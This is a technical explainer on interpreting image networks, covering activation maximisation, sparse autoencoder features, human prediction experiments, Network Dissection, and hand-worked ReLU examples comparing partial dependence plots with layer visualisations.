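In a vision transformer, the closest equivalent of a channel is one position in the list of numbers that describes each patch. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, maximise the number at that position across all patches, which lets them use the same Fourier procedure for three convolutional networks and a transformer, ViT-B/16. For the class "ladybug", all four networks produced red and black spots. The transformer's pictures were more diffuse, with few clear outlines. Its first two layers mostly produced dots, lines and stripes,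 and the fifth produced more complex patterns across the image.

Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the diffuse pictures to the way transformers combine information from the whole image. That is plausible, but the search method could also be a cause, since the Fourier method produced too many fine waves in the transformer that Fel and colleagues studied. VITAL's much clearer pictures of transformer classes suggest that the search method explains at least part of the difference.

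Polysemantic units are a bigger obstacle, and researchers now have a way to choose directions that was missing in 2017. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. In one common version, it calculates

z = TopK(W(x − b)), x̂ = Vz + b

where x is the list of activations in the layer, TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The matrices W and V and the offset b come from training, which makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z is called a feature. Because only a few features may be active at once, each one tends to stand for something more specific than a single unit does. To picture a feature, the analyst maximises its entry in z instead of a unit's activation.

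*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests whether features are easier to understand than single neurons. Raters judged 640 visualisations per layer without knowing which showed features and which showed neurons. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features clearly more interpretable in every layer. The team then labelled about 6,600 features across three transformers and found a progression from colours and lines to parts and objects, much like that in GoogLeNet. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret, such as those that responded to the gap between two objects.

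These visualisations used real images. The team found that features were much easier to understand when the patch with the strongest activation was shown along with the whole image. One early feature responded to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fell within a single patch, which would have been hard to see from whole images alone.

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) combined sparse autoencoders with activation maximisation on ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network. The picture for one feature started as noise, then developed round shapes and finally the dimpled surface of a golf ball. This feature came from the end of the network and was strongly associated with the class "golf ball", so a picture of the class might have looked much the same. Synthesised pictures are more useful for features that no class name describes.

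In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) synthesised pictures of single channels and of sparse autoencoder features from the same layer of a version of Stable Diffusion. One channel produced a jumble of eyes, paws, feathers and fur. One feature produced a human figure, and another produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The images that most activated this last feature shared a diagonal composition but no object or texture. Their shared composition would have been difficult to notice without the synthesised picture.

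Without a good starting image, the search ended in noise for both channels and features. The researchers therefore had Stable Diffusion generate an image while they strengthened the channel or feature, and started the search from that image. Some of the final picture's content may come from this starting image, although for the diagonal feature the starting images were mostly uniform grey and beige strokes and showed less than the result.

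Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the clearer pictures to the autoencoder. Their comparison supports this only in part, because they tuned the settings for channels and features separately and ended up smoothing only the channel pictures. They also judged the pictures by eye, after tuning on 30 channels and 30 features. The blind ratings of the transformer features are stronger evidence that learned directions are easier to interpret than single units, but they concern real images, and there is no comparable test here for synthesised ones.

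## Checking a layer visualisation against real inputs

A synthesised image can activate a unit strongly and still be a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used gradient ascent on a model that predicts brain activity to find an image that would excite a brain area known to respond to faces. The predicted response to the resulting image was about four times as strong as the response to a portrait photograph. The search found an input that drives the model harder than photographs can, and the paper warns that the model does not treat this image as a face in any everyday sense.

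The quickest check is to run the finished picture through the network and compare the unit's activation with its activations on real images. If the picture activates the unit several times more strongly than any real image does, it shows how the unit behaves in a range that ordinary inputs never reach. The picture may still show the right pattern, but the activation alone is not evidence that it does.

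### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

Someone who understands a unit should be able to guess which photographs activate it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) based an experiment on this idea in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using channels of Inception V1. Participants saw up to nine images that activate a channel strongly and up to nine that activate it very little. These images were either synthesised with the method from *Feature Visualization* or real photographs from ImageNet. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the channel more. One came from the very top of the channel's range and the other from the very bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

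In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested a more specific claim by supporters of synthesised pictures, that these pictures separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it, such as a dog's eyes from the rest of its face. If so, people who have seen the pictures should know which part of a photograph matters. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

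| Experiment | Participants | Accuracy with synthesised pictures | Accuracy with real images | Accuracy with no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 323 crowd workers | 67–68% | 66–67% | 60% |

Guessing gives 50% in both tasks, so the synthesised pictures carry some information. But real images were more informative in the easier task, and participants who saw them also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average and felt more certain. Performance did not differ significantly between people familiar with convolutional networks and lay participants. Choosing channels with especially clear pictures, rather than at random, also made little difference. But accuracy fell to about 65% for synthesised pictures and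 73% for real ones when participants saw a single strongly activating image. An analyst should therefore look at several images per unit, including some that activate it least.

One objection is that real images have an unfair advantage, because the test images are also real. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural inputs. That is a good answer for anyone using a visualisation to understand a classifier of photographs, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to know how the network might react to unusual inputs, which this task did not include.

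With covered photographs, the synthesised pictures had no real advantage over the alternatives, including real images, a mixture of both, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Each improved accuracy by only six to eight percentage points compared with no explanation. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object is easier to see, gets 63% right without any explanation. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers, so a lack of effort does not explain the low scores. The squares covering the photographs were all the same size, and a more precise way of covering the relevant detail might have made the task easier. Fel and colleagues later found that MACO pictures help more than the older synthesised ones in a similar task.

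#### Below the maximum

These experiments used images from the extremes of each channel's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the easy task on a larger scale, with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. With real images as explanations, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Synthesised images helped less in every network for which the researchers made them. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, although some classified images far more accurately.

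They then made the task slightly harder for two versions of the network ResNet-50. The explanatory images still came from the top and bottom of the range, but the test photographs came from less extreme positions, such as the 99th percentile. A photograph at that percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the images in the dataset, but in a collection of 1.28 million, about 12,800 images activate it more strongly still. This small change reduced accuracy with synthesised pictures almost to chance. Accuracy with real images also dropped sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

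This is the strongest evidence that we can learn little about the rest of a unit's behaviour from a picture of what activates it most. A unit might respond strongly to one thing and more weakly to another, in which case the explanatory images would have shown the wrong thing. Zimmermann and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the activations they examined form a single hump that tapers off smoothly. But a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars could also produce a smooth hump. In either case, someone who looks only at the images that activate a unit most will misjudge many of the others.

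An analyst can run a small version of this test without recruiting anyone. The analyst sorts the dataset by the unit's activation, looks at a few images from several levels, such as the top, the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, and the middle, and writes down what the unit seems to respond to. The analyst then uses that description to guess which image activates the unit more in each of 40 new pairs, with the activations hidden. Random guessing gets 26 or more right only about 4% of the time, so a score of 26 is reasonable evidence that the description has some value. The score applies only to the activation levels from which the pairs came.

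Testing people on every unit is too expensive for most projects. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that covering the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop an automatic measure. Two simple candidates, how concentrated a unit's activation is within the image and how rarely the unit becomes active, had no meaningful relationship with how well people understood the unit.

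*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a newer method that explains one photograph at a time. The search starts from a real photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever in it activates the unit. In an experiment with photographs that activate a unit strongly but differ from its usual top images, participants predicted which of two similar photographs would also activate it. They were right 58% of the time with the exaggerated photographs, 56% with the unit's top dataset images and 50% with no explanation. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the two-point lead is weak evidence that exaggerated photographs help more than dataset images. The low scores also suggest that unusual activations are hard to explain with either kind of image.

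### Does the network process the picture like a photograph?

A picture synthesised for the class "cat" may produce a high cat score by activating different units from those that photographs of cats activate. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) developed a check for this in *Don't trust your eyes*. Photographs of cats share features such as paws and fur, so they should activate some of the same units. If a synthesised picture explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of those units too.

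They compared activations layer by layer using Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank before calculating the correlation. Suppose a layer has five units. One cat photograph gives activations of 8, 5, 3, 1 and 0, and another gives 40, 6, 2, 3 and 0. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Only two units have swapped places, so the correlation is 0.9. The 40 counts only as the highest rank, however large it is, which is useful because synthesised pictures often produce much higher activations than photographs.

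A correlation is hard to interpret alone, since any two photographs have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled it using two reference values:

scaled similarity = (r_picture − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_picture is the average correlation between pictures of a class and photographs of that class, r_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and r_different is the average between photographs of different classes. If these are 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20, the scaled similarity is (0.22 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.2. The scaled similarity is 1 if the pictures resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if they resemble them no more than photographs of other classes do.

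The researchers applied the check to pictures of classes in Inception V1, because it is clear what a class unit should respond to. They chose ten classes at random and generated ten pictures of each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. The scaled similarity stayed around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a generated picture of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizza are. It rose only in the last third. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity gave the same result.

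Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. They argue that a difference in the earliest layers would be acceptable, because a picture can have unusual colours or textures and still show the right object. The mismatch in the middle layers is more serious, since researchers use these pictures to describe the patterns and object parts that those layers detect.

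Despite this result, the pictures may still be right about the class unit itself. The comparison covers every position in a layer, so a picture filled with repeated patterns may score badly partly because its layout differs from a photograph's. The scaled value is also unstable in layers where r_same and r_different are close, and the researchers left out the few layers where the gap was below 0.01. Even so, a picture that fails the check needs other support before anyone uses it to explain how the network processes a photograph.

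Passing this check would be necessary for a trustworthy explanation but not sufficient. Geirhos and colleagues compare the check to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but cannot rule out a problem that only a blood test would find. For example, an ordinary photograph of a cat would pass easily but would not show whether the cat unit responds to the ears, the fur or the sofa underneath the cat.

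The check is harder to apply to hidden units, because nobody knows in advance what they should respond to. An analyst could replace the photographs of a class with the dataset images that activate the unit most, and compare activations in the layers before it. If the unit responds to several unrelated things, the analyst first has to group those images, as with VITAL.

#### Later methods

*Feature Accentuation* reports a version of this check that uses Pearson correlation. Ordinary synthesised pictures again did badly. The exaggerated photographs did well, and on average resembled photographs of their class more closely than those photographs resembled each other.

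Part of this success comes from the design of the method. The search starts from a photograph and maximises the unit's activation minus a penalty, which grows as the activations in a chosen layer move away from the photograph's. Without the penalty, the results were less like natural images. With a very strong penalty, they were good in early layers but worse in later ones. A moderate penalty worked best. The penalty applies to only one layer, but the similarity extended to others, so the method does not guarantee the whole result.

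A natural-looking result can still mislead. When the researchers started from a photograph of an iguana and maximised "school bus", the search added school bus features, although the photograph had strongly suppressed that class. A viewer might think the network had detected something like a bus in the photograph. To prevent this, the researchers combine the method with a map of the areas that contributed to the original activation, and show the changes only there.

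Görgün and colleagues compare VITAL's pictures with photographs using only the activations of the network's second-to-last layer, so they don't show whether the middle layers process the two alike. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* relies on MACO to keep its pictures within the range of natural images. MACO fixes the strengths of the waves that make up an image but not their phases, and an image with natural strengths and random phases looks like noise. It would be safer to check the pictures directly against real images.

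### What a maximum can reveal

Activation maximisation looks for the highest point of a function, but we can infer little about the rest of the function from that point, however good the search method is. Geirhos and colleagues prove this for an ideal case in which the analyst knows exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activation, and what those two activations are.

Consider two units with a single input x between 0 and 1.

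| Input x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Activation of unit B | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Unit A stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 10 at x = 1. Unit B rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 10 by x = 0.5 and then stays there. Both have a minimum at x = 0 and a maximum at x = 1, so an analyst could get the same pictures for both. (A slight slope on the flat parts would make these the only extremes.) But at x = 0.5, unit A's activation is 0 and unit B's is 10. An analyst who guesses 5 for that input is wrong by 5 for both units, and any other guess is worse for one of them.

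An ordinary network with ReLU activation functions can contain such units. Unit A is 20 × ReLU(x − 0.5), and unit B is 20 × ReLU(x) − 20 × ReLU(x − 0.5).

The general proof follows the same steps. A guess halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the range. For any unit and any rule that turns the pictures into predictions, there is another unit with the same pictures for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. An analyst using the pictures therefore cannot guarantee a smaller error than the halfway guess does without knowing enough about the unit to rule out the alternatives.

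Geirhos and colleagues consider increasingly strong assumptions to see how much knowledge is enough to guarantee a correct prediction. In the table, "no" means there is no guarantee, although a prediction may still be right.

| What the analyst knows about the unit | Can the pictures predict other activations, at least approximately? | Can they show whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
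|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
| The network was trained to minimise its error | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| Its activation never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input, plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
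| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The result for weighted sums is consistent with the earlier example of a unit with weights of 3 and 4, where activation maximisation recovered the weights up to scale. That example fixed the input's length, whereas the theorem lets each input vary between 0 and 1, as pixel values do. The unit then has its maximum of 7 at (1, 1) and its minimum of 0 at (0, 0), as does a unit with weights of 5 and 2. For the input (0, 1), the first unit's activation is 4, which is nearer the maximum, and the second's is 2, which is nearer the minimum. Fixing the input's length would distinguish these two units, but units in deeper layers are not weighted sums of pixels.

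The theorem concerns the worst case. It does not show how often training produces two units with the same pictures and very different behaviour, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem. The theorem is also compatible with the experiments in which people predicted activations better than chance. A person can interpret a particular unit correctly, but can't confirm the interpretation from the pictures alone.

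There is some evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units of Inception V1, Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the search turned when it started from a strongly activating photograph. Units with straighter initial paths had higher scores in the human experiments (the rank correlation between turning angle and score was −0.36). The relationship appeared only for the first few steps of the search, and the researchers call it preliminary.

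The dataset images that activate a unit most strongly have the same limitation, because two units can share their top ten images and respond differently to all the others. Examples from across the activation range help because each adds a known activation at another point, but they do not guarantee how the unit responds between those points.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other methods, such as dataset examples. For instance, if the picture for a unit has a furry texture, an analyst has good reason to suspect that the unit responds to fur. To confirm this, the analyst would collect new photographs of animals with and without fur, and of furry objects such as coats, and measure the unit's activations. Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone who controls a model can change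 its pictures with almost no change to its behaviour on ordinary images, so an outside auditor should not rely on the pictures alone.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Collecting new photographs for every guess takes time. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the comparison with a collection of images called Broden, in which people had labelled almost 1,200 concepts. The concepts include scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours, and most of the labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears. The method checks whether a unit is active in the same places as a concept:

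1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation map for each.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels labelled for each concept.

The score for a unit and a concept is the intersection over union, or IoU:

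IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one area

Both counts include all the images with labels of the relevant kind. If a unit marks 100 pixels, people labelled 150 pixels as "dog", and 50 pixels belong to both areas, the score is 50 / 200 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is labelled with the concept that has the highest score.

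A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Two areas of 1,000 pixels each reach it with an overlap of 77 pixels. The cut-off is low partly because the marked area is small by design. If a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 10%, the score cannot exceed 0.05, even if every marked pixel is correct. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. To judge a claim about a single unit, the reader needs the score itself. For example, a GoogLeNet channel that the method labels a dog detector has a score of 0.203, about five times the cut-off.

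Human raters looked at the image patches that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and judged whether a label described most of them. The test included only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because Broden has few words for simple visual patterns.

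Many units match no concept, including 193 of the 512 channels in one late layer of the network VGG, trained on ImageNet, according to *Learned Features*. Another 91 channels in that layer were labelled as dog detectors, which reflects the many dog breeds in ImageNet. An unmatched channel may still be meaningful, because it could respond to something that Broden does not label, to a mixture of things, or to a pattern for which people have no word. The method also ignores what lowers a unit's activation.

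A count of detectors is a poor basis for comparing networks. Bau and colleagues found the most distinct concepts in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and suggested that deeper networks can be more interpretable. In the 2023 human experiments, however, ResNet-50 was no easier to understand than GoogLeNet. The two studies measured different things, since a layer can contain detectors for many concepts even if its typical unit is hard to understand. Width also affects the count. When Bau and colleagues tripled the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they found many more detectors, but accuracy hardly changed.

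#### The rotation experiment

Labelling single units makes sense only if they are easier to interpret than random combinations of units, and earlier research had suggested that they were not. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. A rotation replaces the layer's 256 units with 256 new ones, each a weighted sum of all the old units, without losing any information.

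Two units are enough to show how this works. Suppose unit a responds only to cats and unit b only to cars. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2

A cat photograph with a = 4 and b = 0 gives u = 2.83 and v = −2.83. A car photograph with a = 0 and b = 4 gives u = 2.83 and v = 2.83. Unit u now has the same activation for cats and cars, so it isn't a detector for either. But a later layer can recover the original units, for example with a = (u − v)/√2, so the network can classify photographs exactly as before.

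After a random rotation of the AlexNet layer, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The layer's power to distinguish between classes stayed the same, because the next layer could reverse the rotation. (*Learned Features* describes this experiment as using VGG trained on ImageNet, but the original paper specifies AlexNet trained on the Places205 dataset.)

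The experiment shows that an accurate network does not necessarily have interpretable units. It also gives an analyst a reason to start with single units instead of random directions. A longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), likewise concludes that units are more interpretable than arbitrarily chosen axes would be. But single units may not be the best choice, since the blind raters of the vision transformers found sparse autoencoder features easier to interpret.

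#### From fixed labels to free descriptions

More recent methods describe units in free text, so they don't need a fixed list of concepts or labels on individual pixels. A 2023 method by Kalibhat and colleagues, cited by Zimmermann and colleagues, uses the image-text model CLIP to describe units from their top images. Free text can describe a unit that responds to something absent from Broden, such as the gap between two objects.

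There is then no outlined area to compare with the unit's activation map. A description based on the top images can also include coincidences in those images, such as a dog always appearing with a ball. Researchers have therefore begun to test the descriptions too. Görgün and colleagues, for instance, evaluate their pictures of hidden units with measures from CoSy, a framework that Kopf and colleagues published in 2024 for judging textual explanations of neurons. An analyst without such a framework can give the description to someone who has not seen the top images and ask them to predict how strongly the unit will respond to new photographs, chosen to span several levels of activation.

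## Both methods applied to one small network

A reader can work out both the partial dependence plots and the layer visualisations by hand when a network has only two inputs. The three networks below take inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 and have one hidden layer. The data have nine rows, one for each combination of x₁ and x₂ when each is −1, 0 or 1. R(z) is the ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

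### Network A: flat plots and four corners

Network A has four hidden units. Its output adds two of them and subtracts the other two:

A(x₁, x₂) = R(x₁ + x₂) + R(−x₁ − x₂) − R(x₁ − x₂) − R(x₂ − x₁)

Since R(z) + R(−z) = |z|, this simplifies to |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|. The table gives the prediction for every row of the data.

| | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
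| x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ = −1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction is positive when the inputs have the same sign, negative when their signs differ, and zero when either input is zero. The bottom line shows the partial dependence on x₁, which is 0 everywhere. The ICE curves are 2x₁ for rows with x₂ = 1, 0 for rows with x₂ = 0, and −2x₁ for rows with x₂ = −1. They cross at x₁ = 0, and their average is flat. The partial dependence plot for x₂ is also flat, because swapping the inputs does not change the prediction.

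A flat average has a different meaning when every ICE curve is also flat. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, describe a researcher who drew curves for single rows of data from a model in commercial use. For one input, the curve was flat in every row the researcher looked at, although the input should have mattered. The cause was a bug that kept the input from reaching the model. (Their software calls these single-row curves partial dependence plots and the average a "global" partial dependence plot, so readers should check which one they have.)

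We can visualise the hidden layer with activation maximisation. This method is mostly used for images, but *Learned Features* points out that it also works on a network for tabular data, where the result is a combination of input values instead of a picture. For the unit R(x₁ + x₂), the gradient is (1, 1) wherever the unit is active. The search below starts from (0.2, −0.1), uses a step size of 0.3, and resets any value above 1 to 1.

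| Step | Input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.1 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.7 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.5) | 1.3 |
| 3 | (1, 0.8) | 1.8 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 2 |

Of the other units, R(−x₁ − x₂) peaks at (−1, −1), R(x₁ − x₂) at (1, −1) and R(x₂ − x₁) at (−1, 1). Two units respond most when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and two when their signs differ, which suggests that the layer tracks whether the signs agree. A reader could have suspected this from the ICE curves but not from the partial dependence plots.

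The whole-layer objective, the sum of the squared activations, is 2x₁² + 2x₂² for this network. It reaches its maximum of 4 at all four corners, so the starting point determines which corner the search finds.

### Network B: the same predictions from other units

Network B has three hidden units:

B(x₁, x₂) = 2R(x₁ + x₂) − 2R(x₁ − x₂) + 2R(1 − x₂) − 2

It looks unrelated to network A but computes the same function. Because x₂ is never above 1, R(1 − x₂) is simply 1 − x₂, and the last two terms reduce to −2x₂. In network A, we can replace each |z| with 2R(z) − z:

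|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| = 2R(x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) − 2R(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)

The terms outside the R functions add up to −2x₂, so the formulas match. Networks A and B therefore give the same predictions within this range, and their ICE curves and partial dependence plots are identical, including the plot for both inputs together.

Their layers look different. In network B, R(x₁ + x₂) peaks at (1, 1) and R(x₁ − x₂) at (1, −1). R(1 − x₂) does not depend on x₁ and reaches its maximum of 2 everywhere on the edge x₂ = −1. A search for that unit's maximum leaves x₁ at its starting value, so searches that start from different values of x₁ end at different points with the same maximum.

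The sum of squared activations in network B is 8 at (1, −1), 4 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and 0 at (−1, 1). Its only global maximum is at (1, −1), although a search that starts near (1, 1) can get stuck at (1, 1). An analyst who saw only these results would have little reason to suspect that the network compares signs. The results are still correct for this layer, as the four corners are for network A's.

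The two networks stop agreeing when x₂ exceeds 1, because R(1 − x₂) then stays at 0. On a grid extended to x₂ = 2, the partial dependence there would be 0 for network A and 2 for network B. An analyst who looked at the hidden units would have known in advance that something changes at x₂ = 1. However, two networks can have different hidden units and still agree for all inputs. For example, replacing 2R(1 − x₂) − 2 in network B with 2R(−x₂) − 2R(x₂) gives a network that matches A everywhere, although its hidden units still differ from A's.

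### Network C: the same layer, different predictions

Network C has exactly the same hidden layer as network A, but its output adds all four units:

C(x₁, x₂) = |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|

The network's prediction equals twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so the signs of the inputs don't affect it. The prediction is 0 for the row (0, 0) and 2 for the other eight rows.

Every picture of the hidden layer is the same as for network A, whether it shows the weights, the activations for a given row or the inputs that maximise a unit. The partial dependence plot does change. For rows with x₂ = 1 or x₂ = −1, the ICE curve is flat at 2, and for rows with x₂ = 0 it is 2|x₁|. Their average is

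PD(x₁) = (2 + 2 + 2|x₁|) / 3 = (4 + 2|x₁|) / 3

which is a V shape that falls from 2 at x₁ = −1 to 1.33 at x₁ = 0 and rises back to 2 at x₁ = 1.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP for x₁ | 0 | 0 | (4 + 2\|x₁\|)/3 |
| ICE curves for x₂ = 1, 0, −1 | 2x₁, 0, −2x₁ | 2x₁, 0, −2x₁ | 2, 2\|x₁\|, 2 |
| Where the units peak | The four corners | (1, 1), (1, −1) and the edge x₂ = −1 | The four corners |
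| Where the whole layer peaks | Tied at the four corners | (1, −1) | Tied at the four corners |

Partial dependence depends only on the data and the function from inputs to predictions, while layer visualisation depends on how the network computes that function. If we drop the three rows with x₂ = −1, the partial dependence on x₁ changes from 0 to x₁ for both network A and network B, because the downward ICE curves are gone. The inputs that maximise each unit stay the same, though a search for the top dataset examples would have fewer rows to choose from.

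Network C also limits what we can conclude from the four corners in network A. The corners show that the layer contains information about the signs, but not that the output uses it. To check whether it does, an analyst has to look at the weights leading out of the layer, which are 1, 1, −1 and −1 in network A and all 1 in network C.

A partial dependence plot can also take a hidden unit as its input. The partial dependence on R(x₁ − x₂) slopes down in network A and up in network C. *Using Deep Learning for Robust Classification of Fast Radio Bursts* (2025) applies this method to a network that estimates whether a source of short radio bursts will repeat. It varies one internal feature at a time, averages the predicted probability over the data, and uses a decoder to show which physical measurements change with the feature. The method needs access to the layer, and it can produce impossible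 combinations of hidden-unit values. In network A, for example, R(x₁ + x₂) and R(−x₁ − x₂) are never both positive, but setting the first to 2 in every row makes both positive at (−1, −1).

### The same freedom in larger networks

Pairs of networks like A and B are common. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes two changes that can be made to any ReLU network without changing its function. One is to reorder the units in a layer. The other is to multiply a unit's bias and all its incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

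Even this rescaling can change a layer visualisation. If we triple the weights into R(x₁ + x₂) in network A and divide its outgoing weight by three, the predictions stay the same and the unit still peaks at (1, 1). But its activation there rises from 2 to 6, so the sum of squared activations is no longer tied across the four corners. It is now 36 at (1, 1) and still 4 at the other three.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) also add units whose outgoing weights are zero. If such a unit, R(x₁), were added to network A, it would peak along the edge x₁ = 1 and its picture would look as meaningful as any other, but it could not affect any prediction.

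Braun and colleagues prove that, in networks with two layers of weights and no activation functions, different hidden layers can produce the same function and the same hidden layer can serve different functions. They also took a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that had learned to recognise handwritten digits, and adjusted its weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before.

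The elephants came from a deliberate search, so they do not show that hidden layers are usually arbitrary. Before the change, the network's activations reflected the digit classes. Braun and colleagues also found that hidden layers can vary much less in networks that keep working when noise disturbs their weights. Training that favours small weights may push networks in this direction. A layer visualisation of an ordinary network can therefore reveal something about its task, but good predictions do not guarantee that it will.

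*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes the published networks most similar to networks A and B. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it over all positions draws a picture. Each hidden unit can be drawn in the same way, which shows its activation for every input and not just its peak. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained another network with the same structure, starting from new random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent.

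The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but their hidden units differ. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists. In the trained copy, the hidden units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers. One weight in the Picbreeder network controlled how far the mouth opened, while changing single weights in the copy distorted the whole skull.

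The difference remained when Kumar and colleagues examined combinations of units, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. Checking combinations matters because the rotation experiment on AlexNet showed that mixing units can hide what a layer represents, so the copy might have looked disorderly only because units were examined one at a time. They also suggest that large models have similarly disorganised layers, but this is a hypothesis, because the evidence from these networks concerns a few small pictures.

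In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) got more regular hidden units from gradient descent by adding a penalty for activations that a second network could not easily compress. Their networks drew nearly identical butterflies with and without the penalty. A small transformer trained with the penalty on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with remainders, learned to solve problems outside its training set in about a twelfth as many steps as one trained with a standard penalty on large weights. This suggests that the organisation of a layer can affect how a network learns, which a partial dependence plot of the finished network would not show. This evidence is indirect because the experiment did not compare networks that already made the same predictions.

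### Why one pixel says little

Partial dependence becomes difficult to use when the inputs are pixels. A 512 by 512 image, the example in the TOPBOTS tutorial, has 262,144 pixels, even before counting colours separately. With 20 grid values and 1,000 images, making a plot for every pixel would take more than five billion predictions. The plot for any single pixel would also be of little use.

Network A shows one reason. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the brightness values of two neighbouring pixels, from −1 for black to 1 for white. The network then gives a positive output when both pixels are dark or both are light, and a negative output when they contrast, so it is a crude edge detector. The partial dependence on either pixel is flat, because a bright pixel can be part of an edge or part of an evenly lit area, depending on its neighbour. Image classifiers rely heavily on such contrasts.

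A pixel also has no fixed meaning across photographs. The pixel in row 100 and column 200 may fall on a cat's ear in one image and on a sofa in the next, so the average mixes unrelated effects. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) notes that pixels within an image are strongly correlated, but changing one does not change the others. Setting one pixel to white in every image puts an isolated white dot on black fur and dark skies, a combination that real photographs rarely contain.

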